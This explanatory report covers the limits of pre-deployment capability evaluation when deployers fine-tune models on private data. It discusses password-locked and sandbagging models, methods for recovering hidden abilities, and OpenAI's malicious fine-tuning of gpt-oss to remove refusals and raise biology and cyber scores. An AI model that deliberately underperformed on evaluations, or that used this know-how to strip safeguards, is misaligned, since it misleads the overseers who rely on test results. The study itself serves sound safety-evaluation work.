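# Private fine-tuning data and the limits of pre-deployment capability evaluation

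## What a capability evaluation tests and what fine-tuning changes

In a pre-deployment capability evaluation, an AI model's developer or an outside body tests what the model can do before it is released. Ability is distinct from tendency, and evaluators want to know whether a model can, for example, find the mistake in a failed virology experiment, even if it would decline to help most people who ask. For the most advanced language models, the tests that most affect the decision to release concern severe dangers such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. Developers publish the results in a system card, a document that accompanies the model.

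After release, other organisations deploy the model. Many of them fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller, chosen set of data or tasks. The data is often private, such as client files, laboratory records or classified documents that evaluators cannot see. The published score describes the model before fine-tuning. How far it understates the capabilities of later versions depends on what the evaluators tested and what the extra training can add.

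### Who tests, and which version

Developers do most of the testing themselves. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model, reports that most of its evaluations were done in-house and that external evaluators tested some iterations. Government bodies also test models. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) evaluates models under agreements with their developers, and it had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has a similar role. Outside testers often have little time. For example, UK AISI's contribution to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that limited testing time reduced the depth of the analysis.

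"The model" can refer to several versions at this stage. Pretraining on a large amount of text produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives and follows instructions unreliably. Further training turns the base model into an assistant that answers questions but refuses some. Developers also make a "helpful-only" version, an assistant without the refusals, for internal use and testing. The public gets the assistant with refusals, usually with filters that block certain requests and answers.

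Refusals can badly distort a capability score, and developers correct for them in different ways. Anthropic took several of its biology scores from an earlier helpful-only snapshot because refusals lowered the final snapshot's results, though the helpful-only one also refused occasionally. CAISI frequently receives models with safeguards reduced or removed. In its tests of laboratory troubleshooting, OpenAI counted each refusal as a correct answer, which gives a deliberately generous estimate. On 60 multiple-choice questions about hands-on laboratory knowledge, this adjustment raised GPT-6 Astra's score from 63.33% to 90.00%. OpenAI uses the expert baseline of 80% as a warning line, so the model exceeded it only because refusals were counted as correct. On questions about well-known published protocols, the adjustment raised the score only from 41.36% to 45.37%, still below the 54% line for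 that test.

Scores also depend on the tools and effort used to obtain them. Elicitation is the effort to bring out a model's best performance, whether through better prompts, tools such as web search, or fine-tuning. Anthropic's biology testers, for instance, generally worked with extended reasoning, web search and research tools switched on. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic papers that evaluate AI, argues that a capability claim that omits the elicitation method describes only a test set-up. How much elicitation is enough is a matter of judgement. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's policy, which counts fine-tuning as elicitation and matches the effort to the resources of the people who might misuse the model. The reviewers approved of the principle but wanted specifics, such as the computing power assumed for fine-tuning. The quoted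 passage also doesn't mention any data those people might hold, which is the relevant resource for private fine-tuning.

### From a score to a release decision

A high score usually determines which safeguards a release needs and rarely blocks the release. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks, has a "High" threshold in biology for models that could meaningfully help novices create known threats, and a "Critical" threshold for models that could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat. GPT-6 Astra exceeded the warning lines on three of the four High tests and on none of the Critical tests, so OpenAI treated it as High and kept the safeguards for that level. In cybersecurity, the same model became the first to reach Critical. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says this finding required stronger protections during development and before release. OpenAI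 released the model two days after publishing it.

Anthropic relies more openly on judgement. It runs automated tests, has experts interview the model, and runs trials to measure how much the model helps people. It then compares the release candidate with the trend in earlier snapshots. If a model might be able to help people with basic training make known biological weapons, Anthropic assumes that it can and applies filters and access controls.

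An understated score therefore does the most harm when it leaves a model just under a threshold and the developer omits a safeguard. It matters less when the developer has already assumed the worst and controls access to the model. Developers lack that control over an open-weight model, because anyone can download, run and fine-tune its trained parameters and switch off the external filters. OpenAI describes its evaluations as "a lower bound on potential capabilities" and names fine-tuning among the things that could raise those capabilities.

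### Four techniques for further training

A language model's knowledge, skills and habits are stored in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Fine-tuning adjusts these same weights, which is why Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, warns against picturing it as a removable filter on a neutral core.

**Supervised fine-tuning** trains a model on pairs of prompts and example answers. It raises the probability that the model assigns to each token (a word or piece of a word) of the example answer, given the prompt and the answer's earlier tokens. In symbols, it minimises −Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁), where x is the prompt and yₜ is the answer's token at position t. A few examples may change the format of answers or draw out something the model could already do. The method requires good answers for the model to imitate.

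**Reinforcement learning** trains a model on its own scored attempts rather than on examples to imitate. The model tries each prompt several times, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. In an example from OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning*, a model learns to answer questions about a fictional company's security from an internal policy document. Half the score depends on choosing the right label (yes, no or needs review), and half on an explanation that a second model grades. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock reinforcement fine-tuning adds support for open-weight models* (2026) advertises that the same technique needs a small set of prompts, where older methods need large datasets. So a deployer's decisive private asset could be a reliable way of telling good work from bad rather than a large archive.

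**Continued pretraining** trains a model further on large amounts of plain text from one field, such as a company's technical archive. As in the original pretraining, the model learns to predict each next token, without example questions and answers. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that models acquire most of their core knowledge during pretraining, so continued pretraining is the natural choice for adding knowledge. But according to AWS, Amazon's cloud computing arm, organisations that use only their own data often find that the model loses foundational abilities as it learns the new material. AWS's remedy is to mix the customer's data with Amazon's.

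**Low-rank adapters** (LoRA, for low-rank adaptation) reduce the computing resources needed for fine-tuning. Full fine-tuning may change every weight, while an adapter leaves the original weights fixed and adds a small trained correction to them. For a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix W, the adapter could be a 4,096 by 8 matrix B and an 8 by 4,096 matrix A, and the tuned model uses W + BA in place of W. Training then adjusts 65,536 numbers instead of about 16.8 million. Because BA has rank at most 8, it cannot represent every change that full fine-tuning could make to W. An evaluator who uses a small adapter may therefore see less improvement than a deployer who fine-tunes the whole model.

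### Who can fine-tune what

Anyone with suitable hardware can apply all of these techniques to an open-weight model, and nobody monitors the result centrally. Casper and colleagues estimate that even thousands of steps of fine-tuning may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. They consider it unclear whether the difficulty of obtaining training data holds people back. This matters because if public substitutes work nearly as well as private data, an evaluator can use them too.

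Customers can fine-tune closed-weight models only through a hosted service, where they upload data and the company runs the training on its own machines and chooses which models and methods to offer. Amazon has been expanding its options. AWS's *Customize a model with fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* lists several of Amazon's own Nova models and an old Anthropic model, Claude 3 Haiku. In February 2026, Amazon added reinforcement fine-tuning for open-weight models, including OpenAI's gpt-oss and the Qwen family. Its Nova Forge service lets companies add their own data at various stages of training, according to Axios' *Amazon debuts Nova Forge and next-gen chips* (2025). AWS says customers can start from early checkpoints, which are saved copies of an unfinished model, and can choose between LoRA and full fine-tuning. A model built from an early checkpoint shares only part of its training with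 the released model, so a test of the released model is weaker evidence about it than about a model fine-tuned from the released one.

OpenAI, by contrast, closed its self-serve fine-tuning platform to new organisations on May 7, 2026. From January 6, 2027, even active customers will be unable to start new jobs, though OpenAI will keep running existing fine-tuned models until it retires the models they are based on. Its reinforcement fine-tuning worked only on o4-mini, a small reasoning model that is now old. The closure doesn't rule out OpenAI training models for individual clients under contract, but in late 2026 ordinary customers who want private fine-tuning mostly use open-weight models and services like Amazon's. UK AISI lists fine-tuning for specific domains and the launch of a fine-tuning service among the changes after release that could justify testing a system again.

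### Private data without training

A deployer can also supply private data at run time without changing the weights. In retrieval, software searches the deployer's documents for passages relevant to a question and adds them to the prompt. Lin distinguishes the places where such a system keeps information: the weights, the current prompt and conversation, and external stores such as a database. Fine-tuning changes the weights, whereas retrieval copies material from an external store into the prompt. Deployers can update the store in minutes and remove a document when a client leaves, neither of which is easy with trained weights.

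Retrieval can make up for a surprising amount of missing knowledge. Casper and colleagues describe a 2025 experiment in which a model that knew almost nothing about biological threats answered questions about them effectively when its prompt included a textbook or paper containing the answer. That was an easy case because someone had already found the right source. People who know a field search it better than outsiders do, and the same may be true of models, but Casper and colleagues knew of no direct test of this in large models.

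Evaluators can imitate retrieval if they can obtain suitable data. One of the biology tests in the OpenAI system card gives the model 5,000 labelled variants of a virus shell, along with a programming environment and web search, and asks it to predict how well 1,100 other variants will package. Three newer tests use unpublished experimental data from scientific collaborators. Evaluators can therefore sometimes obtain private data, but a few borrowed datasets are not enough to anticipate what every hospital, bank or ministry holds.

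### The elicitation gap

The elicitation gap is the difference between the score that evaluators report and the score of the best version someone could make from the same model. It has three sources:

- **Refusals.** The model has the ability and declines to use it. A helpful-only version, or light fine-tuning, removes most of this part.
- **Latent capability.** The model has the ability but does not show it under ordinary prompting. Better prompts, tools or fine-tuning can bring it out, and the data for that need not contain any new knowledge.
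- **New knowledge or skill.** The model lacks something that a deployer's data supplies. An evaluator without that data, or a good substitute for it, cannot measure this part by working harder.

Suppose an evaluator tests a model on 100 specialist questions before release, and a deployer later fine-tunes the model on private records and tests it on the same questions.

| Version of the model | Correct answers | Gain over the previous row |
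|---|---|---|
| As released | 30 | |
| Without refusals | 45 | 15, from questions it had declined |
| After the evaluator's fine-tuning | 55 | 10, from latent capability |
| After the deployer's fine-tuning on private data | 75 | 20, from knowledge or skill in the data |

An evaluator that reports a score of 30 understates the model's capability by 45 points. It could have found 25 of those points with its own resources, but the other 20 depend on data it didn't have.

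The share of a gap that elicitation recovers is

(tuned − base) / (reference − base)

where "base" is the starting score, "tuned" is the score after elicitation and "reference" is the best score attainable. For the evaluator's fine-tuning this gives (55 − 30) / (75 − 30) = 25/45, or about 56%. Removing refusals alone recovers 15/45, or 33%.

The formula is easy to misuse. If the evaluator uses the score of the model without refusals as the base, the same fine-tuning recovers only (55 − 45) / (75 − 45), or 33%, so a percentage means little without its base. Choosing the reference is harder, because the evaluator has no deployer's score before release. If it uses its own best result of 55 instead, it will report 100% recovery and see no gap.

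The example also assumes a clean division between the last two rows. If a real deployer gained 20 points, some of them might come from latent capability that the evaluator's weaker training had missed. To find out, someone would have to repeat the deployer's training with public data of similar size and quality and compare the scores. Researchers can create a known reference by hiding an ability themselves. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024), a model performs well only when the prompt contains a password, and its score with the password is the reference.

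## Experiments that hide a capability and recover it by fine-tuning

Because the score with the password is known, password-locked models let experimenters measure how much of a hidden ability fine-tuning brings back.

### Locking an ability behind a password

Ryan Greenblatt, Fabien Roger and colleagues introduced password-locked models in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*. They define a model as having a capability if some reasonable prompt produces good answers. A reasonable prompt can ask the model to translate like a professional, for example, but it can't supply the ability itself by including a French–English dictionary.

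To lock a model, the team trained it to answer well when a problem came with the password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. For coding, the stronger model was Deepseek-7B-Coder, with about seven billion parameters, and the weaker one was Pythia-1B, with about one billion. The password was the sentence "This problem is quite special, read it carefully!", placed at the start and end of the prompt. Most of the training examples with weak answers included a wrong password, such as a remark about swordfish, so that the model would answer well only when given the right one.

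The team locked models on four main tasks: writing code, solving maths problems, explaining mistakes in code, and answering multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. They used separate problems for locking, unlocking and final scoring, so a model couldn't raise its final score by memorising answers it saw during unlocking.

### Recovery from example answers

The first unlocking method was supervised fine-tuning without the password. For code and maths, GPT-4 wrote the example answers. On tasks with long answers, a single example often recovered most of the hidden performance, and 512 examples worked little better than four. Scores for code and maths came close to those the locked models achieved with the password. Each run took about an hour on a single GPU.

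Recovering the hidden capability on MMLU by fine-tuning took a few hundred examples. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest that a multiple-choice answer is less informative than a full written solution and easier to memorise. A choice among four letters conveys at most two bits, whereas a written solution also shows a method.

The quality of the examples mattered more than their number. When Llama-7B, a weaker model, wrote them, the locked models outperformed Llama-7B but stayed below their scores with the password, however many examples they saw. The ability to explain mistakes in code was also difficult to unlock. Fine-tuning on good reference explanations left the models well short of their scores with the password, while explanations written by the team's own strongest model recovered nearly all of the lost performance. The locked model had the ability all along but probably couldn't imitate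 the reference explanations well. Real evaluations can have the same problem. Anthropic had tested Claude 3 for dangerous capabilities by fine-tuning it on answers from an earlier Claude, and the team argues that its result weakens the conclusions that can be drawn from such a test.

Recovery also carried over to problems unlike the training examples. The team fine-tuned the model on 512 examples from one area, such as algebra, and tested it on the others. In maths, this worked as well as training on every area at once. Training on maths also helped to unlock code, and vice versa. On MMLU, the transfer varied by subject but was usually strong. It mostly persisted even when each subject had its own password, although those locks hid the abilities less completely to begin with. An evaluator may therefore not need examples from the exact area of concern, at least when a single training process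 hid all the abilities.

Fine-tuning may remove the lock easily only because fine-tuning created it. To check, the team trained tiny models, with 18 million parameters, on an artificial task in which the password applied from the start of training. Unlocking these models took two to four times as much data as unlocking models locked afterwards, but the number of examples was still small.

### Recovery by trial and error

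Greenblatt and colleagues used reinforcement learning for cases where an evaluator can recognise a good answer but can't write one. A correct answer scored 1 and an incorrect answer scored 0. In one version, the locked model made 640 attempts per round and then trained on the best 64, so fifty rounds required 32,000 attempts. In another version, the model made two attempts at each problem and learned to prefer the better one.

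Both versions recovered most of the hidden performance on writing code and explaining mistakes. They did much worse on maths, because a model that imitates Pythia-1B almost never solves a maths problem, and reinforcement learning can only strengthen correct answers that the model produces. A model locked to produce near-random text had the same problem in an extreme form. Training on a few mediocre examples before switching to reinforcement learning often gave high scores in fewer steps.

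This weakness probably matters more outside the laboratory. The locked models had learned to make weak attempts at the task, which gave training something to reinforce. Greenblatt and colleagues warn that a model with a naturally hidden ability may never happen to use it during training. They had also deliberately trained the strong behaviour into the model, which may have made it unusually easy to recover.

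### Harder locks and conflicting results

In *The Elicitation Game* (2025), Felix Hofstätter and colleagues made a password-locked ability harder to recover by adding circuit-breaking, which trains the model to divert its internal activations (the numbers it computes while processing a prompt) away from the useful ones whenever the password is absent. They then compared prompting, fine-tuning and steering as ways to recover the ability. Steering adds a fixed adjustment to the activations without changing the model's weights.

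On multiple-choice questions, prompting unlocked both the ordinary and the circuit-broken models, while steering failed. On coding tasks, only fine-tuning unlocked the circuit-broken models. Combining techniques also seemed to help. The team concluded that evaluators should fine-tune whenever they can.

Two papers from 2026 complicate this advice. Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026), in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, locked eleven models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. (Sandbagging means deliberately underperforming on a test.) Fine-tuning recovered between 90% and 103% of the gap, where a figure above 100% means that the unlocked model beat its own password score. But a different form of steering did just as well, recovering 94% to 101%. Instead of adding an adjustment to the activations, they set one component of them to a chosen value:

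h → h − (h·v)v + t v

Here h is the list of activations, v is the direction along which locked and unlocked behaviour differ, and t is the value observed when the model answers honestly. In one small model, the value was −28 when locked and +68 when unlocked. Accuracy stayed low until the value had moved about 60% of the way, to around 31, and then jumped. An adjustment that falls short of this threshold barely improves accuracy, which may explain why the earlier steering failed.

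Finding t takes only a few examples of honest behaviour, but the experimenters got these by using the password, which evaluators would not have. Without it, recovery of hidden knowledge about biological and cyber weapons fell to about 28%. Fine-tuning needs correct answers but not the password.

Nearly every method Le and colleagues tried failed against circuit-breaking. On their own circuit-broken model, even fine-tuning recovered no more than 19% of the gap. The model still had the ability, since it scored within four percentage points of its ceiling when given the password, but an evaluator who saw only the fine-tuning result could easily have concluded otherwise. They also found that some types of test can overstate recovery. On the circuit-broken model from *The Elicitation Game*, steering seemed to recover 89% of the gap when the model only had to pick a letter, but just 35% when it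 also had to write coherent text.

*Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) retested versions of a Mistral model from *The Elicitation Game*. Its results for the ordinary password locks reverse the usual ranking. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, and guessing would give about 25%.

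| Method | Password-locked, base | Password-locked, assistant | Circuit-broken, base | Circuit-broken, assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing the first words of the model's answer | 57 | 50 | 61 | 25 |
| Five solved examples in the prompt | 58 | 51 | 27 | 28 |
| Fine-tuning with a small adapter | 39 | 21 | 55 | 34 |
| Full fine-tuning | 28 | 18 | 58 | 29 |

Simple prompting beat fine-tuning by a wide margin on both password-locked models. Fine-tuning results also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 17 points across five full fine-tuning runs on the locked base model. One possible reason is that the training examples came from a pool of 400 MMLU questions, whereas the original experimenters had hidden answers to questions about hazardous knowledge. These results are hard to reconcile with the near-complete recovery that Le and colleagues report for their own locked models, and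 they suggest that the details of a fine-tuning run matter a great deal. Because one failed attempt at fine-tuning is weak evidence that an ability is missing, an evaluator should try several methods, repeat the runs and report the best result.

### Does fine-tuning just teach the test?

One objection to the whole approach is that if enough data would raise any score, a fine-tuned score seems to measure only the training data, not the original model. For example, training a model on a billion tokens of virology papers would almost certainly raise its score on a virology test.

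The objection mostly fails for the password experiments, because the final problems were new to the model and one GPT-4 solution can't teach a model to program. Greenblatt and colleagues also checked whether fine-tuning on any examples would break the lock, by training the locked models on bad answers from the weak model they imitated. Scores rose slightly on two of the four tasks, which was surprising, but far too little to explain the main results.

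*Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025) reports that training just 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters can recover up to half of the gap between a pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one. Recovering 95% of the gap takes between thousands and tens of thousands of parameters, a tiny fraction of a model with billions. At 16 bits each, 100 parameters hold at most 1,600 bits, about as much as 200 characters of text. That is far too little to store a new subject, so most of the information behind the improvement must already have been in the model's other weights.

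"Up to half" is the best case, though. Pretrained models often fail because they don't answer in the expected form, so learning the format may account for some of the gap. Because the full fine-tuning score is the reference, the percentage also can't measure anything that full fine-tuning missed.

The objection is stronger when the model is fine-tuned on a billion tokens of virology papers, because that much training could well teach it something new. Whether the score is still useful depends on the decision it's used for. If the developer plans to publish the weights, other people can train the model on the same papers, so the higher score is the relevant one. If the model will stay behind a service that doesn't offer fine-tuning, users can't reach that score by fine-tuning, so it's a poor measure of the risk they pose. Evaluators still need to know how much of the gain came from the data,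 because that determines who else could achieve it.

### Separating recovery from teaching

Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose a way to measure this. A model sees training examples one at a time and must predict each answer before training on it. An answer that the model expects costs few bits to record, and a surprising one costs many. The measure adds up these costs and subtracts what the same number of new answers would cost the finished model:

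EDL = Σ ℓᵢ − n × L

EDL stands for excess description length. Here ℓᵢ is the model's loss on answer i just before it trains on that answer, n is the number of examples, and L is the finished model's average loss on a new answer.

Suppose three models each train on 100 yes-or-no questions. At first they can only guess, so each answer takes one bit to encode. Once a model has mastered the task, an answer takes 0.1 bits.

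| What happens in training | Cost during training | Cost of 100 new answers afterwards | EDL |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model masters the task after 5 examples | 5 + 9.5 = 14.5 | 10 | 4.5 bits |
| The model masters the task after 60 examples | 60 + 4 = 64 | 10 | 54 bits |
| The answers are random, so there is nothing to learn | 100 | 100 | 0 bits |

The first two models end up equally good, so an evaluator who looked only at final scores couldn't tell them apart. But the first needed very little information, which suggests it already had the ability. In the last row, a model might memorise all 100 random answers, but this wouldn't help it with new ones, so the measure stays at zero.

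In experiments that Donoway and colleagues preview, each additional example contributed less than the one before when training drew out an existing ability, but the contribution per example could rise at first when training taught a new one, because the model needed several pieces before any became useful. *Bits That Count* (2026), which applies the same measure to several model families, finds that recovering an existing ability takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching a new one to comparable performance.

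In the most telling experiment, Donoway and colleagues first taught models a skill such as multiplication. Fine-tuning on a task that had previously required teaching then behaved like recovering an existing capability, and the amount of information involved fell by a factor of roughly 10 to 100. Whether a dataset teaches a capability or elicits it therefore depends on what the model already knows. The same private records might have to teach a weak model a great deal, while a stronger model would need only a few of them to apply skills it already has.

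The measure has limits that matter for private data. So far, it covers supervised fine-tuning but not reinforcement learning. It also averages over all the test questions, so knowledge of one rare but dangerous procedure would barely change the result. For example, if training saves one bit per answer on 1% of the questions and nothing on the rest, the average saving is only 0.01 bits. An evaluator can compute the measure only for data it holds.

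### The chess experiment

Even when a model has an ability, fine-tuning may fail to elicit it because the data is in the wrong format. A chess experiment supports this. Researchers asked gpt-3.5-turbo, an older OpenAI chat model, for the next move from random points in several thousand games and measured how often it proposed an illegal move.

They presented the games in two formats that contained the same information. In one, the prompt contained the whole game so far as a single block of standard chess notation. In the other, the moves alternated between the user's messages and the model's replies, as if the two were playing. Before fine-tuning, small changes of wording also affected the share of illegal moves, which ranged from about 5% to just over 25% among the prompts that reliably produced something resembling a chess move.

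Fine-tuning removed most of the differences due to wording. After fine-tuning, five versions that used the single block played very similar moves, but the versions that used alternating messages were still clearly worse at making legal moves. None of the fine-tuned versions matched gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, a related model designed to continue text, which made illegal moves only 0.1% to 0.25% of the time without fine-tuning. An evaluator who chose alternating messages would have underestimated the model and had no reason to suspect it.

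This result comes from one model, one game and a hosted fine-tuning service whose inner workings the researchers couldn't see. Other researchers replied that the training may have been too weak. Too few passes through the data or a poor learning rate can ruin a run, and OpenAI may have used a very small adapter. The model had also probably read a huge number of games in standard notation, which would make its chess play unusually sensitive to format. These are good reasons not to conclude that fine-tuning generally fails, but they give little reason to trust a fine-tuned score as an upper limit on capability, because any evaluator could make the same mistakes. After release, many deployers will try many formats, and some may find a better one than the evaluator did.

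### When a fine-tuned score can bound the risk

Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* describes the assumptions an evaluator would need to treat a score as an upper limit. It separates two tasks: anticipating what people could do with the model, such as adding tools or fine-tuning it, and anticipating what the model itself might do in use if it had underperformed in the test.

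For the second task, Redwood Research breaks the argument for fine-tuning into three steps. A model that underperforms on the test problems must also underperform on the training problems, or training has nothing to correct. Training must then penalise the poor answers, and the penalty must change the model's behaviour.

Each step can fail. Suppose an evaluator trains the model on five dangerous tasks and tests it on five others. If the model holds back on only one task, and that task is in the test half, the training doesn't target that behavior. Example answers written by humans may also be worse than what the model could produce by its own methods. On one set of research tasks, AI agents checked their score about eight times as often as human experts did, and training a model to work like a human could make it perform worse. Reinforcement learning needs no human examples, but a model could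 deliberately avoid trying the strategies that would reveal its ability.

A more encouraging argument is that if a model performs badly because of a simple habit, such as refusing or holding back, fine-tuning on a few examples should remove it, whatever caused it. The password experiments largely support this. But Redwood Research points out that experimenters can check recovery only up to a level of performance that someone has already observed. They can't build a locked model to test for an ability that nobody knows how to bring out.

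The first task, anticipating what people could do with the model, is closer to the problem of private data. For this, Redwood Research proposes comparing the labour and skill of the evaluator's testers with those of the people they stand in for. A hundred full-time contractors, for instance, would probably outmatch any likely group of lone terrorists. The comparison doesn't include data. A hospital's engineers may be fewer and less skilled than the evaluator's testers and still build a better medical model, because they have its records.

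With a few good examples and several methods, an evaluator has a fair chance of finding a latent capability, but experiments on password-locked models can't show how much those records would add. The experimenters chose abilities that the model already had or could easily acquire, so even 100% recovery shows only that the evaluator could find abilities of that kind. Greenblatt and colleagues caution that their method may be a poor guide to the harm a model could cause after fine-tuning that expands its abilities.

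## OpenAI's worst-case fine-tuning of gpt-oss

In August 2025, OpenAI released two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b. Before publishing the weights, its researchers fine-tuned the larger model to make it as dangerous as they could in biology and cybersecurity, then tested it. They called this malicious fine-tuning and described it in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. Unlike the experimenters who locked models with passwords, OpenAI's researchers had no known score to recover, and they trained the model on specialist data as well as removing its refusals. Their study is therefore a better guide than the password experiments to what a deployer's data might add, though still an indirect one.

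OpenAI ran the exercise because it cannot add safeguards to an open-weight model or revoke access after release, as its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) explains. Many users won't have the skill or incentive to remove a model's safeguards, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, but highly motivated attackers are a concern. Testing how often the released version refuses dangerous requests gives little idea of what these attackers could get from it.

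### The assumed attacker and the training

The researchers assumed an attacker who understands machine learning, has good training software, can collect data on the dangerous subject, and can spend a seven-figure dollar sum on computing. They used the reinforcement learning software that OpenAI uses for its own reasoning models, which gave them an advantage over most such attackers. After removing the refusals from a near-final copy of gpt-oss-120b, they trained one version for biology and another for cybersecurity.

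OpenAI trained the biology version to search the web while it reasoned, because its earlier work had found that browsing raises scores on biology tests. The training data included public sets of biology questions and OpenAI's own sets, including one on hands-on laboratory knowledge built with Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity consultancy. The researchers also made a new set by having o3, then one of OpenAI's best models, insert mistakes into laboratory protocols from the internet, and they trained gpt-oss to find them. They chose this task because it was the one on which the model lagged furthest behind human experts.

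OpenAI trained the cybersecurity version on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver must exploit a deliberately vulnerable program to find a hidden piece of text. The model had a terminal with standard security tools and could browse the web. To stop it from looking up the answers, the researchers blocked every site they could find that contained solutions.

OpenAI compared the results with o3, which it had judged to be below its High threshold in every category of severe risk it tracked. For biology, it also tested three Chinese open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, without fine-tuning them. To estimate what browsing might add to an open model, it included Perplexity Deep Research, a commercial search product apparently based on DeepSeek R1.

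### Biology

OpenAI used four main biology tests and had human experts take versions of them for comparison:

- **Hands-on knowledge.** These unpublished multiple-choice questions cover things that people usually learn in a laboratory or from colleagues. The experts' most common answers were right 80% of the time.
- **Long-form threat questions.** The model writes detailed answers about the stages of creating a biological threat. OpenAI put the expert baseline at roughly 20%.
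- **Published protocols.** ProtocolQA describes a well-known procedure with a serious mistake in it and the failed result, and the model has to suggest a fix. Nineteen scientists with PhDs took the 108 questions. Their median score was 42%, and OpenAI used 54% as its line.
- **Unpublished protocols.** For TroubleshootingBench, scientists wrote down 52 procedures that they had used themselves and that aren't available online, then added mistakes. Twelve other experts took the test, and OpenAI set the line at their 80th percentile, 36.4%.

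The table shows how the scores changed as the researchers added each part of the training. The model scores come from *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Papernotes' summary of the study. They fit OpenAI's written account except on hands-on knowledge, where the researchers put the tuned model one point ahead of o3. The model card, like this table, puts o3 first.

| Version | Hands-on knowledge | Long-form threat questions | Published protocols | Unpublished protocols |
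|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b as released | 68.0 | 0.0 | 26.5 | 23.0 |
| Refusals removed | 67.0 | 62.5 | 22.5 | 23.7 |
| Browsing training added | 75.4 | 66.9 | 25.6 | 24.6 |
| Biology data added | 75.7 | 71.5 | 28.2 | 25.7 |
| o3, without refusals and with browsing | 76.9 | 72.0 | 39.2 | 32.2 |
| Expert line | 80 | 20 | 54 | 36.4 |

The largest gain came from removing refusals. The released model scored zero on the long-form questions because it declined to answer them. Once it stopped refusing, it scored 62.5, or 87% of its final score of 71.5. Refusals made no real difference to the scores for hands-on knowledge, where browsing training added about eight points. On the two protocol tests, all the training combined added less than three points, and the model remained well below the experts.

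The final step, adding biology data, is the closest the study comes to measuring the effect of a deployer's private data. This step raised the four scores by 0.3, 4.6, 2.6 and 1.1 points. Some of OpenAI's tests have margins of error several points wide, so these gains may be partly noise. An evaluator who stopped after removing refusals and adding browsing would have reported nearly the same capability.

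SecureBio, a non-profit that works on risks from biotechnology, ran four further tests. On average, the tuned model did about as well as o3 and three to five points better than DeepSeek R1 with browsing. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal body that reviews such results, concluded that the tuned model did not reach High in biology.

### Cybersecurity

Training on the 264 challenges barely changed the cybersecurity results. On the professional-level challenges, which the researchers had kept for the final test, the tuned model did slightly better than the released one, but the difference was within the margin of error. The tuned model still scored three percentage points below o3.

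OpenAI's cyber ranges are harder. Each is a simulated network where the model has to plan an attack and carry out several steps in the right order. No model solved any of the five ranges unaided. The study reports some successes with hints, whereas the model card reports none. OpenAI didn't measure a human baseline for either kind of test, but the researchers expected a cybersecurity professional to solve all the ranges and most of the challenges.

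The researchers explain the lack of progress in cybersecurity by comparing it with biology, where most of the gains came from removing refusals and training the model to browse. Neither helped much here. The released model had never refused a task in these tests. Browsing was available, but the tuned model didn't try it 74% of the time, and it found something useful only 4% of the time. Most failures had little to do with knowledge of cybersecurity. The model misjudged time limits, mishandled its tools, and abandoned promising approaches too soon. It had already had extensive training in working as an agent, so the researchers weren't surprised that a few hundred more exercises didn't fix these problems.

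Other methods did no better. The researchers tried supervised fine-tuning on successful solutions written by a precursor of o3, and they also had the model generate several possible next steps and choose the best. Neither raised scores by more than four percentage points. They then estimated how far an attacker could get by simply trying again, using the formula

pass@k = 100 × (1 − (1 − p)^(k^α))

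Here pass@k is the percentage of challenges that the model solves at least once in k attempts, p is its chance of success on one attempt, and α reflects how independent the attempts are. If p is 10% and the attempts are fully independent (α = 1), pass@12 is 72%. If the model tends to repeat its mistakes and α is 0.5, pass@12 is only 31%. Using the curve that best fitted their results, the researchers estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set. An attacker looking for flaws in open-source code could make that many attempts, but someone trying to go unnoticed on a live system probably couldn't.

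These results suggest that private cybersecurity data wouldn't have made this model much more dangerous. A security company's records of real intrusions could have taught it new techniques, but it was failing for more basic reasons. The same records might be far more useful to a model that manages its time and tools well.

### What the training data left out

OpenAI's researchers describe their training sets as fairly small and incomplete. The cybersecurity set, for instance, had many cryptography puzzles but no real-world zero-days, which are software flaws still unknown to their maker. Companies that investigate attacks hold data on zero-days.

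In biology, OpenAI used the material most like a laboratory's private records, 52 unpublished protocols from scientists' own work, only to test the model. It trained the model on protocols from the internet, with mistakes generated by o3. The model therefore scored 25.7% on the unpublished protocols without having been trained on such records. A large laboratory could train a model on thousands of its own protocols, including notes on what really went wrong, and the study does not estimate how much that would help.

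The researchers acknowledge that many harmful capabilities depend on combining knowledge rather than on reasoning, and that further pretraining might therefore have achieved more than reinforcement learning. They didn't try it on gpt-oss, but they had some indirect evidence about its likely effect. OpenAI had filtered hazardous material out of gpt-oss's pretraining data, leaving it with half as much biology-related data as o4-mini. After both models were trained in the same way to remove refusals, they performed about equally well on biology questions. The researchers concluded that filtering hadn't produced an easy safety gain and, more tentatively, that attackers might not gain much quickly by training gpt-oss on additional biology text.

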